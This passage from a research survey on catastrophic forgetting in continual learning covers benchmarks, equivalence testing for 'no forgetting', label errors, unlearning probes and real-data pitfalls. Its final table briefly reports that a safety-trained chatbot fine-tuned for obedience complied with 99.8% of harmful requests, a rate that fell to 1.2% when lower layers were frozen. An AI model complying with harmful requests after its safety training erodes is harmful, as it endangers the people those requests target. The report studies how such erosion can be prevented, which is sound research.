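where η/N is the learning rate. If an input is always zero in the second task, its weight never changes. Two tasks that use entirely separate inputs therefore can't interfere with each other, however different their rules are. Consistent with this, the student retained the first task best when the inputs overlapped little and the rules were similar.

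They also found that the student often forgot much of the first task and then recovered some of it while still training only on the second. They call this overshoot, and it is another reason to test more than once.

### A simulated drive

Teacher networks are exact but very simple. Hess and colleagues used their simulated city, which looks more like a real street, to make three training sequences:

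- **New classes:** trees, then street lamps, then people, then vehicles, with a background class throughout.
- **Less light:** the same classes in five steps of decreasing brightness, from 76.8 to 1.2 lux.
- **New weather:** the same classes in clear weather, rain, snow, fog and cloud.

Only the first of the three sequences is class-incremental, and the other two are domain-incremental. The network classified small pictures cut from about 15 minutes of video per stage, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. With joint training, the network solved all three sequences almost perfectly, so neither its capacity nor the pictures prevented high accuracy.

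Storing 200 old pictures per stage and replaying them kept accuracy close to that of joint training in all three sequences. How well the other methods worked depended heavily on what changed. Replaying generated pictures prevented nearly all the loss when new classes arrived, but worked less well when the weather changed. The researchers suspect that puddles and other effects of weather were harder to generate than new objects. Elastic weight consolidation, Learning without Forgetting and a similar method helped somewhat with new classes, but in the other two sequences they did worse than a network with no protection against forgetting.

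A method's success with new classes is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle a change in conditions. It is less clear why the protective methods did so badly, because average accuracy doesn't show whether they forgot clear weather or were too rigid to learn fog.

#### Removing the change

The brightness sequence allowed a more direct test of the cause. Without any protection against forgetting, accuracy fell from 99.2% after the first stage to 90.9% after the fifth. Repeating the training on pictures reduced to the ratios between their red, green and blue values, which dimming barely affects, raised final accuracy to 95.3%. Using only whether each pixel was brighter or darker than its neighbors raised it to 99.4%, with no sign of forgetting.

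The network, the objects and the order of the stages were the same each time, so the forgetting must have depended on how brightness changed the input. Once that difference was removed, an ordinary network could learn all five stages in turn. This remedy works only if someone knows in advance what will change and can remove it without removing what the classifier needs. It doesn't work for new classes, because they change the correct labels as well as the images.

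The three sequences can't show whether new weather causes more forgetting than new classes, because the researchers didn't match them for difficulty and the number of possible answers grew only in the first. The scenes also used only seven trees, two car models and one street lamp, so a network could do well by memorizing them.

### Five thousand shapes

Most image benchmarks have too few classes to show what happens over hundreds of tasks. With Infinite dSprites, Dziadzio and colleagues generated 500 tasks of ten new shapes each. Each shape appeared in all 625 combinations of five sizes, five orientations, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions. After each task, they tested the network on all the shapes introduced so far.

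| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation, Learning without Forgetting and a similar method | Accuracy collapsed within about ten tasks |
| Replay from a store of 20,000 pictures | Accuracy began to fall after a few dozen tasks and was much lower after 500 |
| Dark Experience Replay, which also reproduces the network's earlier outputs, with 5,000 pictures | 40% after 200 tasks |
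| L2P, with a pretrained network | Below 60% on the first task, then a rapid fall |

The size of the store explains much of the result for replay. The store holds 20,000 pictures, which is about 50 per shape after 40 tasks but only four after 500. A benchmark that stopped at ten or twenty tasks would have missed the decline. Forgetting explains only part of L2P's failure, because L2P scored below 60% before it had anything to forget. Its prompts apparently couldn't adapt a network pretrained on photographs to plain black-and-white shapes.

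A method that the researchers designed for this dataset rules out the explanation that the shapes are too hard to tell apart when there are thousands of them. Its network learns to estimate a shape's size, orientation and position rather than its class, and the method uses the estimate to return the shape to a standard form. A separate program compares the result with one stored picture of each shape and picks the closest. After training the network on 2,000 shapes, the researchers added a stored picture for each of 1,000 shapes that it had never seen. The method classified those new shapes with 93% accuracy, choosing among all 3,000.

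Accuracy on earlier shapes improved as this network learned more tasks, even though nothing protected its weights. The pictures arrived in the same kind of sequence as before, but the question stayed the same because a shape's position means the same thing in every task. This suggests that new pictures alone needn't cause forgetting, and that much of the forgetting comes from changing the answers the network must give.

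The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this network received the true size, orientation and position of every training shape, along with a clean picture of each class. A contrastive network given the clean pictures but not the true values lost accuracy over time, though more slowly than with plain fine-tuning. So the clean pictures alone don't explain the first network's success. The size, orientation and position values may explain a good part of it, and real photographs rarely come with them.

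### Does similarity between tasks help or hurt?

The student networks forgot most when the tasks were moderately similar. But in Lai and colleagues' tests of different class orders on photographs, most methods were more accurate when neighboring tasks were more similar. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers defined similarity differently and measured different outcomes. Two studies from 2026 use other definitions.

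In an experiment reported in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network learned one task, then four others, then a final task that shared some of its classes with the first. The fewer classes the first and final tasks shared, the more the network forgot. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers programs that learn by trial and reward, reports that task similarity alone had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. The effect of similarity seemed to depend on how complex the tasks were.

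| Study | What makes tasks similar | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, student networks | Teachers have similar feature weights | Rise in error on the first task | Worst at intermediate similarity |
| Lee and colleagues, blended pictures | The second task includes more of the first task's pictures and labels | Rise in error on the first task | Worst at intermediate similarity |
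| Asanuma and colleagues | Overlapping inputs; similar rules | Error on the first task | Lowest with little overlap and similar rules |
| Lai and colleagues | Class names in neighboring tasks have similar meanings | Final average accuracy on all classes | Usually rises with similarity |
| *Formalizing Forgetting* | The tasks share classes | Forgetting | Falls as more classes are shared |
| *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* | Similarity of reinforcement-learning tasks | Forgetting | No significant separate effect |

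Sharing classes is a special case because a later task that contains some of the old classes gives the network new examples of them, much like replay. In class-incremental learning the tasks have no classes in common, so by this definition they are all equally dissimilar. Refreshing old classes may not explain everything, though. In another experiment in *Formalizing Forgetting*, forgetting increased as a similar task moved further from the first one in the sequence. If only refreshing mattered, we would expect the similar task to help most when it came last.

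The findings from the student networks and the class orders can both be true. In the student networks, greater similarity sped up early progress on the second task. A classifier could therefore gain more from similarity while learning new classes than it lost through forgetting old ones, and its final average accuracy would still rise.

Changing the class order affects similarity within tasks as well as between them. To make neighboring tasks more alike, Lai and colleagues had to put similar classes, such as apples and pears, in different tasks, which made the classes within each task less alike and probably easier to learn. The student-network experiments avoided this side effect, but the networks could not confuse one task with another because each task had its own readout. In a class-incremental test, similar tasks could add such confusion. Lai and colleagues give a theorem that ranks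 class orders by error, but they describe it as a result about an upper bound on the error, and not every method they tested followed the trend.

The photographs may also cover only part of the range of similarity. If ordinary photographs are always at least moderately similar, as their shared edges and textures suggest, then more similarity would mean less forgetting even if forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. The blended clothing pictures are some evidence against this, because the peak appeared there too.

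So the results don't directly conflict, but no one has shown that they agree. Neither the experiments with student networks nor those with class orders can show how similarity affects forgetting when a classifier must choose among all its classes. An experimenter could test this with a generator that varies similarity from none to nearly complete while keeping each task's difficulty fixed. The classifier would use one head for all classes, and the experimenter would record both the loss on the first task and the final average accuracy.

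## What would show that a classifier has not forgotten?

A company that adds intents to its message classifier needs to know whether the classifier still recognizes the old ones. A forgetting score near zero isn't enough to show this, because the classifier may never have learned the old intents properly, or the test may have had too few items to reveal a loss.

"No forgetting" can also mean that the classifier still answers old items as well as before, or only that someone could recover the old knowledge, for example by training a new head. On the customer messages, a linear probe reached 91% while only about 10% of Pythia-410m's own answers were correct. A test too weak to detect a loss supports neither claim, and the tester should call its result inconclusive.

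### Can the test detect a loss?

One check is to run a positive control, a learner known to forget, on the same data and score it the same way. If the control also appears to forget nothing, the test can't show that any other learner has kept its old classes.

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a control on models that move a robot arm in response to camera images and written instructions. One model, Pi0, learned ten simulated tasks in turn, each requiring it to put a different grocery item in a basket. Replay used recorded steps from earlier tasks. The table shows how often Pi0 succeeded at a task it had just learned, and how many percentage points that success rate fell on average at later stages.

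| Stored steps per old task | Success when just learned | Average later loss | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 69.6 points | Not reported |
| 10 | 87.5% | 51.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 88.5% | 4.3 points | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 89.7% | −1.1 points | 3.4 points |

Without replay, the same model lost 70 points on the same tasks, so an insensitive test can't explain the result with 1,000 stored steps. But the test may still miss a small loss. With 100 stored steps, the average loss was smaller than its standard deviation across runs, so a few runs couldn't reliably distinguish a loss of that size from none.

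#### Was there anything to lose?

A model can show little forgetting because it is bad at learning, as Liu and colleagues point out. They trained a version of Pi0 from scratch, without its usual pretraining. Its later loss, averaged over three groups of tasks, was −3.9 points, about the same as the pretrained version's −3.2. But its success rate was only 65.5%, against 86.3% with pretraining.

A low starting point also limits how far a score can fall. On a harder group of tasks, with only ten stored steps per task, a small network lost 34 points from a starting success rate of 37%, and a large pretrained model called GR00T lost 77 points from 85%. Each lost about nine tenths of its success rate. A tester should therefore report the accuracy on each task just after the model learns it and the accuracy of random guessing. The difference between them is roughly the most that forgetting could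 remove.

Very easy test items can also hide a loss. In the four-cluster example, suppose the random errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1. The boundary between left and right could then move a quarter of the way toward one of the centers, and the classifier would still get more than 99.9% of the items right.

### Classifiers that can hardly forget

Some classifiers score well on forgetting because later training can change little in them. *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2023) introduced one such baseline, SimpleCIL, which is a version of the nearest-average classifier described earlier. It runs on a frozen pretrained network, so later training never alters the features or the stored averages. If the tester kept the set of possible answers fixed, SimpleCIL would give the same answers at every stage, so we know without running the test that its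 forgetting would be exactly zero.

SimpleCIL's forgetting isn't zero by the usual formula, because some items from old classes are closer to the average of a new class than to the average of their own. *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports forgetting of 2.3 to 8.1 points for SimpleCIL on photographs of food, cars, human actions and scenes. Two methods that train prompts for the same pretrained network lost between 4.6 and 25.8 points. Putting half of the classes in the first task roughly halved SimpleCIL's measured forgetting, although this couldn't have improved its memory.

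A frozen network may still be a good choice for a company, since it keeps the old classes stable by design, but the company then needs to check whether the classifier can learn new ones. On photographs of aircraft, SimpleCIL finished at 37.2%, while RanPAC reached 79.8% with the same pretrained network. *PASS++* (2024) reports that a frozen network on CIFAR-100 had good accuracy on old classes but quite low accuracy on new ones. Even among methods that keep training their features, *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found many that reduced forgetting but left the network unable to keep learning.

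### How small a loss can the test rule out?

An ordinary significance test assumes that accuracy hasn't changed and looks for evidence that it has. Finding no significant change isn't evidence that accuracy stayed the same. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that one would also expect this result from too little data.

Equivalence testing reverses the assumption. The tester assumes that the change is too large to ignore and needs evidence to reject that:

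1. Before the test, choose a margin, the largest change that wouldn't matter in practice.
2. Measure the change in accuracy and calculate its 95% confidence interval.
3. Conclude that the accuracies are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

Non-inferiority testing, the one-sided version of equivalence testing, is usually enough for forgetting, because a rise in accuracy on old classes isn't a problem. It requires only that the largest accuracy loss in the confidence interval be smaller than the margin.

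Suppose a classifier scores 90% on 1,000 items from its old classes before learning new ones, and 90% on a different 1,000 items afterwards. The measured loss is zero, and its 95% interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.026, or 2.6 points

This result can't rule out a loss of two points. Testing on the same 1,000 items both times gives a more precise answer, because differences in difficulty between the two sets no longer matter. Only the items whose result changed then contribute to the uncertainty. If b is the share that went from right to wrong and c is the share that went from wrong to right, the loss is b − c, and the interval extends on either side by

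1.96 × √([b + c − (b − c)²] / n)

If 4% of the items changed, half in each direction, this is 1.2 points. The table shows what a tester could conclude with a margin of two points in several cases.

| Test | Measured loss | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different sets of 1,000 items | 0 | −2.6 to 2.6 | Inconclusive |
| Same 1,000 items; 20 newly wrong, 20 newly right | 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 | Any loss is below the margin |
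| Same 1,000 items; 25 newly wrong, 15 newly right | 1.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 | Inconclusive |
| Same 10,000 items; 250 newly wrong, 150 newly right | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | A real loss, but below the margin |

In the third row, an ordinary significance test would find no significant change (p is about 0.15), and a careless tester might report this as "no forgetting". In the last row, the classifier has almost certainly forgotten something, but less than the amount the tester chose to treat as important.

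Reusing the items also makes it easier for a good classifier to pass. If the true loss is zero and 4% of the items change between right and wrong, the classifier will pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin about 89% of the time with the same 1,000 items, but only about 32% of the time with two different sets of 1,000.

#### Choosing the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses a margin of two points, fixed in advance. The margin is two points because a test with 2,000 items couldn't show a smaller difference, and the paper recommends a smaller margin for users if mistakes are serious for them. For forgetting, a margin based on how serious mistakes are seems better. A company might decide, for example, that it can tolerate one more wrong answer per hundred messages, and then work out how many test messages it needs.

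It also matters when researchers choose the margin, because someone who already knows the interval can always pick a margin just wide enough to contain it. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) discusses what happens when researchers choose the margin after seeing the data.

The tester also has to state which reference the margin is measured against. If the tester compares accuracy among 10 intents with accuracy among 150, accuracy could drop by the whole margin just because choosing among more intents is harder. Comparing the classifier with a jointly trained one on the same messages avoids this problem, and still counts it as an error when the classifier mistakes an old message for a new intent.

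#### Other runs and individual classes

The 1.2-point figure accounts only for chance in the choice of test items, not for variation across random seeds or class orders. Class order alone can change accuracy by many points. To make a claim about a training method, the tester has to train several classifiers and treat the loss in accuracy of each as one observation. If those losses have a standard deviation of one point, five runs give an interval of 1.2 points on either side of the mean, and three runs give 2.5. Using more test items wouldn't narrow these intervals much.

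The average over the old classes can also stay inside the margin while accuracy on one class drops sharply. To claim that no intent has got worse, the tester has to check each one, and the 30 test messages per intent in the customer-message dataset are too few. Suppose the classifier originally got 27 of an intent's 30 messages right and still gets all 27 right. At 95% confidence, it could now be misclassifying up to about 10% of the messages with that intent that it used to get right. If it had originally got 300 right and lost none of them, the limit would be 1%.

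### Counting the items that change

Accuracy can be the same before and after training even if the classifier has forgotten some answers, because gains elsewhere can offset the losses. In the second row of the table above, the classifier now gets 20 messages wrong that it used to get right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count these losses separately from the gains. They argue that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

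They compared nearly 30 language models before and after further training, using 12 public benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, some of the answers that change from right to wrong were only lucky guesses in the first place. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. They then subtract

forgetting expected by chance = [(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

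The first factor is the share of questions the model got right by luck. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and 10% of the answers went from right to wrong. The formula subtracts two points from that 10%, leaving 8%. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match its formula.) The model could have truly known at most 73.3% of the answers beforehand, so it could not have forgotten more than that.

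The correction seems too small. A model that knows 73.3% of the answers, guesses the rest, and learns and forgets nothing between two tests would score about 80% both times. But if it guessed afresh in the second test, 5% of its answers would go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, because it applies the overall error rate of 20% to the guessed questions, where the model is wrong 75% of the time. The models in the study also chose their words partly at random, which could change their answers between tests. Testing an unchanged model twice would measure both effects directly.

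Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting even with this correction, which probably leaves some false forgetting in the results. Some of the apparent losses also came from answers in the wrong format, such as a number when the question asked for a letter.

The raw counts need less correction for the message classifier, because it always gives the same message the same answer and lucky guesses are rare with 150 intents. But retraining will change some answers even if nothing is forgotten. Comparing two jointly trained classifiers that differ only in their random seed would show how many changes to expect.

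### Unchanged scores on familiar items

A classifier can also pass every check described so far and still fail on items that differ from its training data. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues found this with the robot model Pi0 in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026). They repeated the earlier experiment with 1,000 stored steps per task, then tested the same tasks under seven kinds of change: new backgrounds, camera angles, lighting, object layouts, robot starting positions, sensor noise and reworded instructions.

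The table shows success rates and average later losses, both in percentage points. The figures for changed conditions are averages over the seven kinds.

| Tasks | Familiar conditions: success when learned | Familiar conditions: later loss | Changed conditions: success when learned | Changed conditions: later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bowl, different places | 79 | 2.6 | 52 | 40 |
| Different objects | 91 | −0.5 | 64 | 48 |
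| Different goals | 72 | −1.7 | 47 | 42 |
| Mixed, harder tasks | 56 | −3.6 | 18 | 16 |

The model forgot almost nothing under familiar conditions. Under changed conditions, it performed worse even when it had just learned a task, which isn't forgetting. But it then lost most of the ability it had. On the mixed tasks, the measured loss was 16 points. This is about the highest loss possible, because the success rate started at 18% and the formula counts the last of the ten tasks as a loss of zero.

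Ruiz and colleagues had suspected that replay might cause this, because the stored steps all come from familiar conditions and could narrow what the model handles well. Linear probes suggested that much of the information was still in the model's features. A probe trained on features from familiar conditions located the robot's hand poorly under changed conditions, but a probe trained on the changed conditions recovered much of the accuracy.

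The study used one model, one replay method and one random seed. It also can't show that learning new tasks caused the loss. If Pi0 had trained on the first task for ten times as long, it might have adapted too closely to familiar scenes and lost the same robustness. A control trained for the same amount of time on the first task alone would help separate these explanations.

For the message classifier, the equivalent is the comparison of familiar and held-out templates described earlier, extended to changes such as spelling mistakes.

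### Erasing a class on purpose

Forgetting is the goal in machine unlearning, where engineers try to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. They often count this as a success once the model stops giving correct answers about that data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested this standard by erasing one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with several existing methods. They then trained a linear probe on each network's frozen features, using data from all ten classes.

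| Network | Own accuracy on the erased class | Probe accuracy on the erased class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |

The last four networks never recognized the erased class, but the probe recovered it from three of them far better than from a network that had never trained on it. The probe scored 70.2% on SSD and 45.1% on the network that had never trained on the class, where it could use only features learned from other images. Only about 25 points of SSD's score can therefore be attributed to the erased class. Using the 10% expected from guessing as the baseline would overstate this as 60 points.

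Yong and colleagues also tried to restore the class by training on just five of its images, and the results didn't always agree with the probe. Seven of ten networks that had never seen the class reached 90% accuracy on it, after 44 to 48 passes over the data. SSD needed 25 to 35 passes. Amnesiac didn't reach 90% in any of three attempts, despite its high probe accuracy. SCRUB, which had seemed almost fully erased in the probe results, needed only four or five passes, but its accuracy on the other nine classes fell to zero. Whether knowledge counts as recoverable therefore depends on the recovery method and on how much loss of accuracy on other classes is acceptable.

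Yong and colleagues tested whether a network's features differed from those of a properly retrained one. They first measured how much ten retrained networks differed from each other. The verdict could be a detected difference, no detected difference, or inconclusive. An eleventh retrained network, used as a control, showed no detected difference on five of the six measures and was inconclusive on the sixth. They caution that even "no detected difference" doesn't prove complete erasure. A tester could use the same design to check for retention by training ten joint classifiers and seeing whether a classifier trained in stages falls within their range.

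## How far do the results carry over to real corpora?

A generator can give every message one correct label, keep all the classes the same size and never bring an old class back. Real corpora rarely have any of these properties, and each difference can make forgetting look larger or smaller than it is.

| Feature of real data | Effect on measured forgetting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong test labels | Usually a little lower, sometimes higher | The test can't detect a loss on an item it already scores as wrong, but a classifier that stops repeating the labelers' mistakes seems to forget |
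| Overlapping classes | Higher | Some old items really do fit a new class, and nobody knows how many |
| Unequal classes | Lower on average, higher for rare classes | Large classes dominate an average over items, while even an ideal classifier may give up on a rare class |
| Classes that return | Lower | Later training refreshes them |
| Classes that change | Either | A test may cover only the old form or only the new one |
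| Several labels per item | Higher if the test accepts one answer | The classifier may name a newer object that is also in the picture |
| Overlap with pretraining | Lower | The network already had useful features before the first task |

### Wrong and disputed labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how many test labels are wrong in ten popular datasets. They trained classifiers to flag suspicious labels, then had five paid workers review each flagged item (in the largest datasets, only a sample of them). A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The last column below is the score of a classifier that always gives the true class.

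| Test set | Wrong labels | Highest score for a truthful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% | 99.85% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.54% | 99.46% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 5.85% | 94.15% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5.83% | 94.17% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 1.09% | 98.91% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | 97.10% |

These ceilings are approximate. In CIFAR-100, the workers rejected 585 of 10,000 labels, but a majority agreed that the label was simply wrong in only 355 cases. The workers couldn't agree on most of the others. If only the 355 clear mistakes are counted, the ceiling is about 96.5%. It could also be below 94%, because nobody reviewed the images that the classifiers hadn't flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the ImageNet test images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the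 earlier estimate.

A classifier can also score above the ceiling by repeating the labelers' mistakes, if the training and test labels contain the same mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the wrong test labels more often than smaller networks. This may help explain why the corrected ImageNet labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2% for ordinary trained classifiers, but by 5 to 6% for language models that accept images.

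The effect on forgetting follows from a simple formula. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, then

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy on correctly labeled items + e × agreement with the wrong labels

Suppose accuracy on the correctly labeled items falls from 80% to 60%, and e, the share of wrong labels, is 5.85%. If agreement with the wrong labels stays the same, the measured drop is 18.8 points instead of 20. If the classifier had learned many of the wrong labels, and its agreement with them falls from 40% to 10%, the measured drop is 20.6 points. Both distortions are small compared with a fall from 98% to 10%. But a 30-point change in agreement with the wrong labels moves measured accuracy by 1.8 points, which is nearly all of a two-point margin in a test for no forgetting.

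Label errors also matter more as classifiers improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of vision benchmarks, found that 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images the audit had flagged as mislabeled. *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) traced 35% of a leading model's mistakes on a set of scanned documents to problems with the labels. When a good classifier gets items wrong that it used to get right, a tester should therefore check the labels of those items first.

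### Overlapping and unequal classes

When real classes overlap, the accuracy of a jointly trained classifier is the best available substitute for the highest possible accuracy. Classes of unequal size are harder to handle, because even an ideal classifier can look as if it has completely forgotten one of them.

The generated messages about cards and checkbooks show how. Suppose that the two checkbook intents come first, and the ideal classifier gets 90% of their messages right. Then the card intents arrive and make up 95% of all messages. The generator still swaps the object word in 10% of messages, so the word "checkbook" appears in

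- 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of messages that are really about cards
- 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of messages that are really about checkbooks.

A customer who writes "checkbook" is now more likely to mean a card. The classifier with the highest overall accuracy always predicts "card", so its accuracy on the old intents drops from 90% to zero without any forgetting. This happens whenever checkbooks make up less than a tenth of the messages.

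By contrast, an average over all messages can hide that the classifier has completely forgotten a rare intent. A report on unequal classes should give both the average over items and the average over classes, and compare each with the result of joint training on the same mixture.

Recent studies of language models rarely test this. Kim and colleagues built all five of their streams from seven public datasets. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) uses two of the same seven, CLINC150 and Banking77, along with a collection of encyclopedia descriptions. Of the two, only Banking77 has classes of noticeably unequal size, and other researchers have criticized some of its labels, according to *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024).

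Researchers may simplify the set of classes even when the messages come from real use. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) tests class-incremental learning on questions and commands to a home assistant, but it keeps only the most frequent intents, split into five tasks of five intents each. This leaves out the rare intents, which are the hardest to measure. Its second test, on conversations between therapists and clients, keeps the unequal classes and the unequal amounts of data per subject, but the classes stay the same between tasks and only the subject changes.

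*Azimuth* (2022) reports finding 18 labeling mistakes in the evaluation set of an intent dataset much like the customer messages. It describes the data as relatively clean, unlike the messy data seen in real use. So a benchmark made of messages that people wrote can still be unrealistic in other ways.

### Classes that change form

*When Classes Evolve* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Stage-Bench, a benchmark in which every class has an early and a late form, such as a larva and the butterfly it becomes. It has 18,895 images of 200 classes from ten domains. The classifier learns the classes in groups of ten, starting with the early forms in each group and then moving to the late forms. It must give both forms of a class the same label without being told which form an image shows.

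Zhang and colleagues measure forgetting in two ways. Forgetting between classes is average forgetting, calculated for each class instead of each task. Forgetting within classes covers only the early forms. It is the average share of a class's original accuracy lost by the end, with any improvement counted as zero. All twelve methods started from the same pretrained CLIP network, and the table shows five of them.

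| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting between classes | Forgetting within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | 23.1% | 26.2 points | 58.6% |
| iCaRL | 33.1% | 24.3 points | 36.4% |
| DCE | 38.9% | 22.2 points | 22.6% |
| MOS | 41.3% | 19.9 points | 24.4% |
| STAGE | 56.4% | 16.9 points | 7.5% |

SimpleCIL can hardly forget on ordinary benchmarks because each class arrives only once, but it has the worst score for forgetting within classes on Stage-Bench. There, a class returns in its late form, and SimpleCIL updates the stored average without preserving the early form. STAGE, which Zhang and colleagues designed for this benchmark, keeps the early average permanently and learns to predict the late one from it. STAGE kept its lead over MOS across five class orders, with final accuracy averaging 56.7% against 41.2%.

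The last two columns of the table aren't comparable, because one is in points and the other is a share of the starting accuracy. Forgetting within classes is also due partly to the growing number of classes, not only to the change of form, since the first test of an early form may involve only ten classes and the last involves 200.

Two other results in the paper suggest that the change of form may not be the main cause. In the domain of objects, tested on its own with 20 classes, SimpleCIL's forgetting within classes was only 3.5%. And when Zhang and colleagues merged the two forms, so that the classifier learned both at once, all eight methods they tried ended with lower accuracy than when the forms arrived separately (36.3% against 41.3% for MOS). Learning the forms one after the other therefore did not reduce these methods' accuracy overall. A control stream without the late forms would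 help to measure how much forgetting they cause.

Stage-Bench is also tidier than most real collections. It has roughly equal numbers of early and late images, the early form always comes first, and the annotators discarded any image whose stage remained unclear.

### Several labels, and classes that return

A photograph labeled "desk" may also show a monitor. If "monitor" is one of the new classes, the classifier may switch from one correct answer to another, and the tester will count this as forgetting. This could happen often in ImageNet, where Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the test images fit more than one class. Such images have misled researchers before. Models score lower on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected the same way as the original, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the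 drop to its larger share of images with several valid labels.

In some applications, the classifier has to find every label that applies. Farthofer and Masana (2026), in *Multi-Label Cardinality-Incremental Learning*, were motivated by semiconductor factories, where one silicon wafer can have several defect patterns. They trained networks first on images with at most one label, then on images with two, then three, and so on. Every class appears in the first task and keeps returning in new combinations, so their stream isn't class-incremental.

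The table shows mean average precision after the last task, in percent. This measure is high when, for each class, the network gives the highest scores to the images that contain that class. The PASS method stores class averages instead of images.

| Method | Wafer maps | PASCAL VOC photographs | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 100 | 94 | 79 |
| Replay | 94 | 92 | 74 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 76 | 91 | 70 |
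| Learning without Forgetting | 81 | 89 | 66 |
| PASS | 86 | 85 | 47 |

On the photographs, fine-tuning without protection against forgetting finished only three and nine points below joint training. Farthofer and Masana conclude that a classifier forgets less when old classes return. This is plausible, but they didn't compare against a stream without returning classes, and pretraining the photograph networks on ImageNet may account for part of the result. If they are right, a benchmark in which no class returns will overstate the forgetting of a classifier that keeps seeing its old classes in use.

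Fine-tuning did cause a different kind of damage, which Farthofer and Masana call cardinality bias. The network had trained last on crowded images and gave too many labels to every image. On COCO, it found 89% of the labels that applied, against 78% for joint training, but only 30% of the labels it gave were correct, against 66%. A tester who checked only whether the network still found the old classes would conclude that fine-tuning had worked better than joint training.

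### Choosing a method with simulated data

If results on artificial data carry over to real data, a company should be able to use them to choose a method. Feillet, Popescu and Hudelot (2024) tested this in *Recommendation of data-free class-incremental learning algorithms by simulating future data*. They assumed that the company has its first group of classes and knows roughly how many more will come, and in what size of group. The procedure is:

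1. Give a language model the names of some existing classes and ask for similar ones.
2. Have an image generator produce pictures of each new class.
3. Train each candidate method on the real first task, followed by the generated ones.
4. Choose the method with the highest average incremental accuracy.

The comparison covered six methods that store no old images, on three real datasets of 1,000 classes each (general objects, living species and landmarks). Each dataset had six schedules, ranging from five large groups of classes to a hundred small ones after a large first task. In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset and schedule, the method chosen by simulation was also the best on the real images. On average, the chosen method was 0.32 points less accurate than the best one, and in the worst case 4.22 points.

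Always using the same method would have been worse. BSIL, which retrains the whole network, was the best method in nine combinations, but it averaged 12.5 points below the best because it did very badly when there were many small groups. FeCAM, which keeps its features fixed, was best in six and averaged 2.4 points below the best.

However, the simulation's success may be due more to the schedule than to the simulated pictures. A simple rule based on the published results, choosing BSIL if new classes arrive at least 100 at a time and FeCAM otherwise, would have picked the best method in 15 of the 18 combinations, with an average shortfall of 0.03 points. The comparison is unfair to the simulation because the rule was made with hindsight, but it shows that the number and size of the groups nearly determined which method was best.

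The simulated data still had to be somewhat realistic. Feillet and colleagues first tried to make new classes by rotating or blending pictures of landmarks, but all the methods then had very low and nearly equal scores, so their ranking was meaningless. Even in the better simulation, the generator drew some lion's mane mushrooms with fur or a whole lion's head. Current generators would probably make fewer such mistakes.

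These results are evidence that a ranking can carry over when the simulation starts from the company's own classes and copies its schedule. They don't show that the simulation predicts how much a method will forget, which is a harder test.

### Freezing layers on real tasks

Zheng and colleagues tried freezing the lower layers in the language model trained on data about invented people, and also in four settings they describe as real-world. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better only in the first row. "After task 1" means the lower layers could change during the first task.

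| Setting | What the figure measures | No freezing | Best version | Six layers frozen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety-trained chatbot, fine-tuned to be obedient | Harmful requests it complies with | 99.8 | 1.2 (six layers) | 1.2 |
| Eight different tasks in turn | Average test score | 47.4 | 53.2 (three layers) | 51.9 |
| Editing facts | Successful edits | 62.5 | 70.9 (one layer, after task 1) | 51.5 |
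| Learning new concepts | Accuracy on trained questions | 36.0 | 42.2 (two layers, after task 1) | 30.3 |

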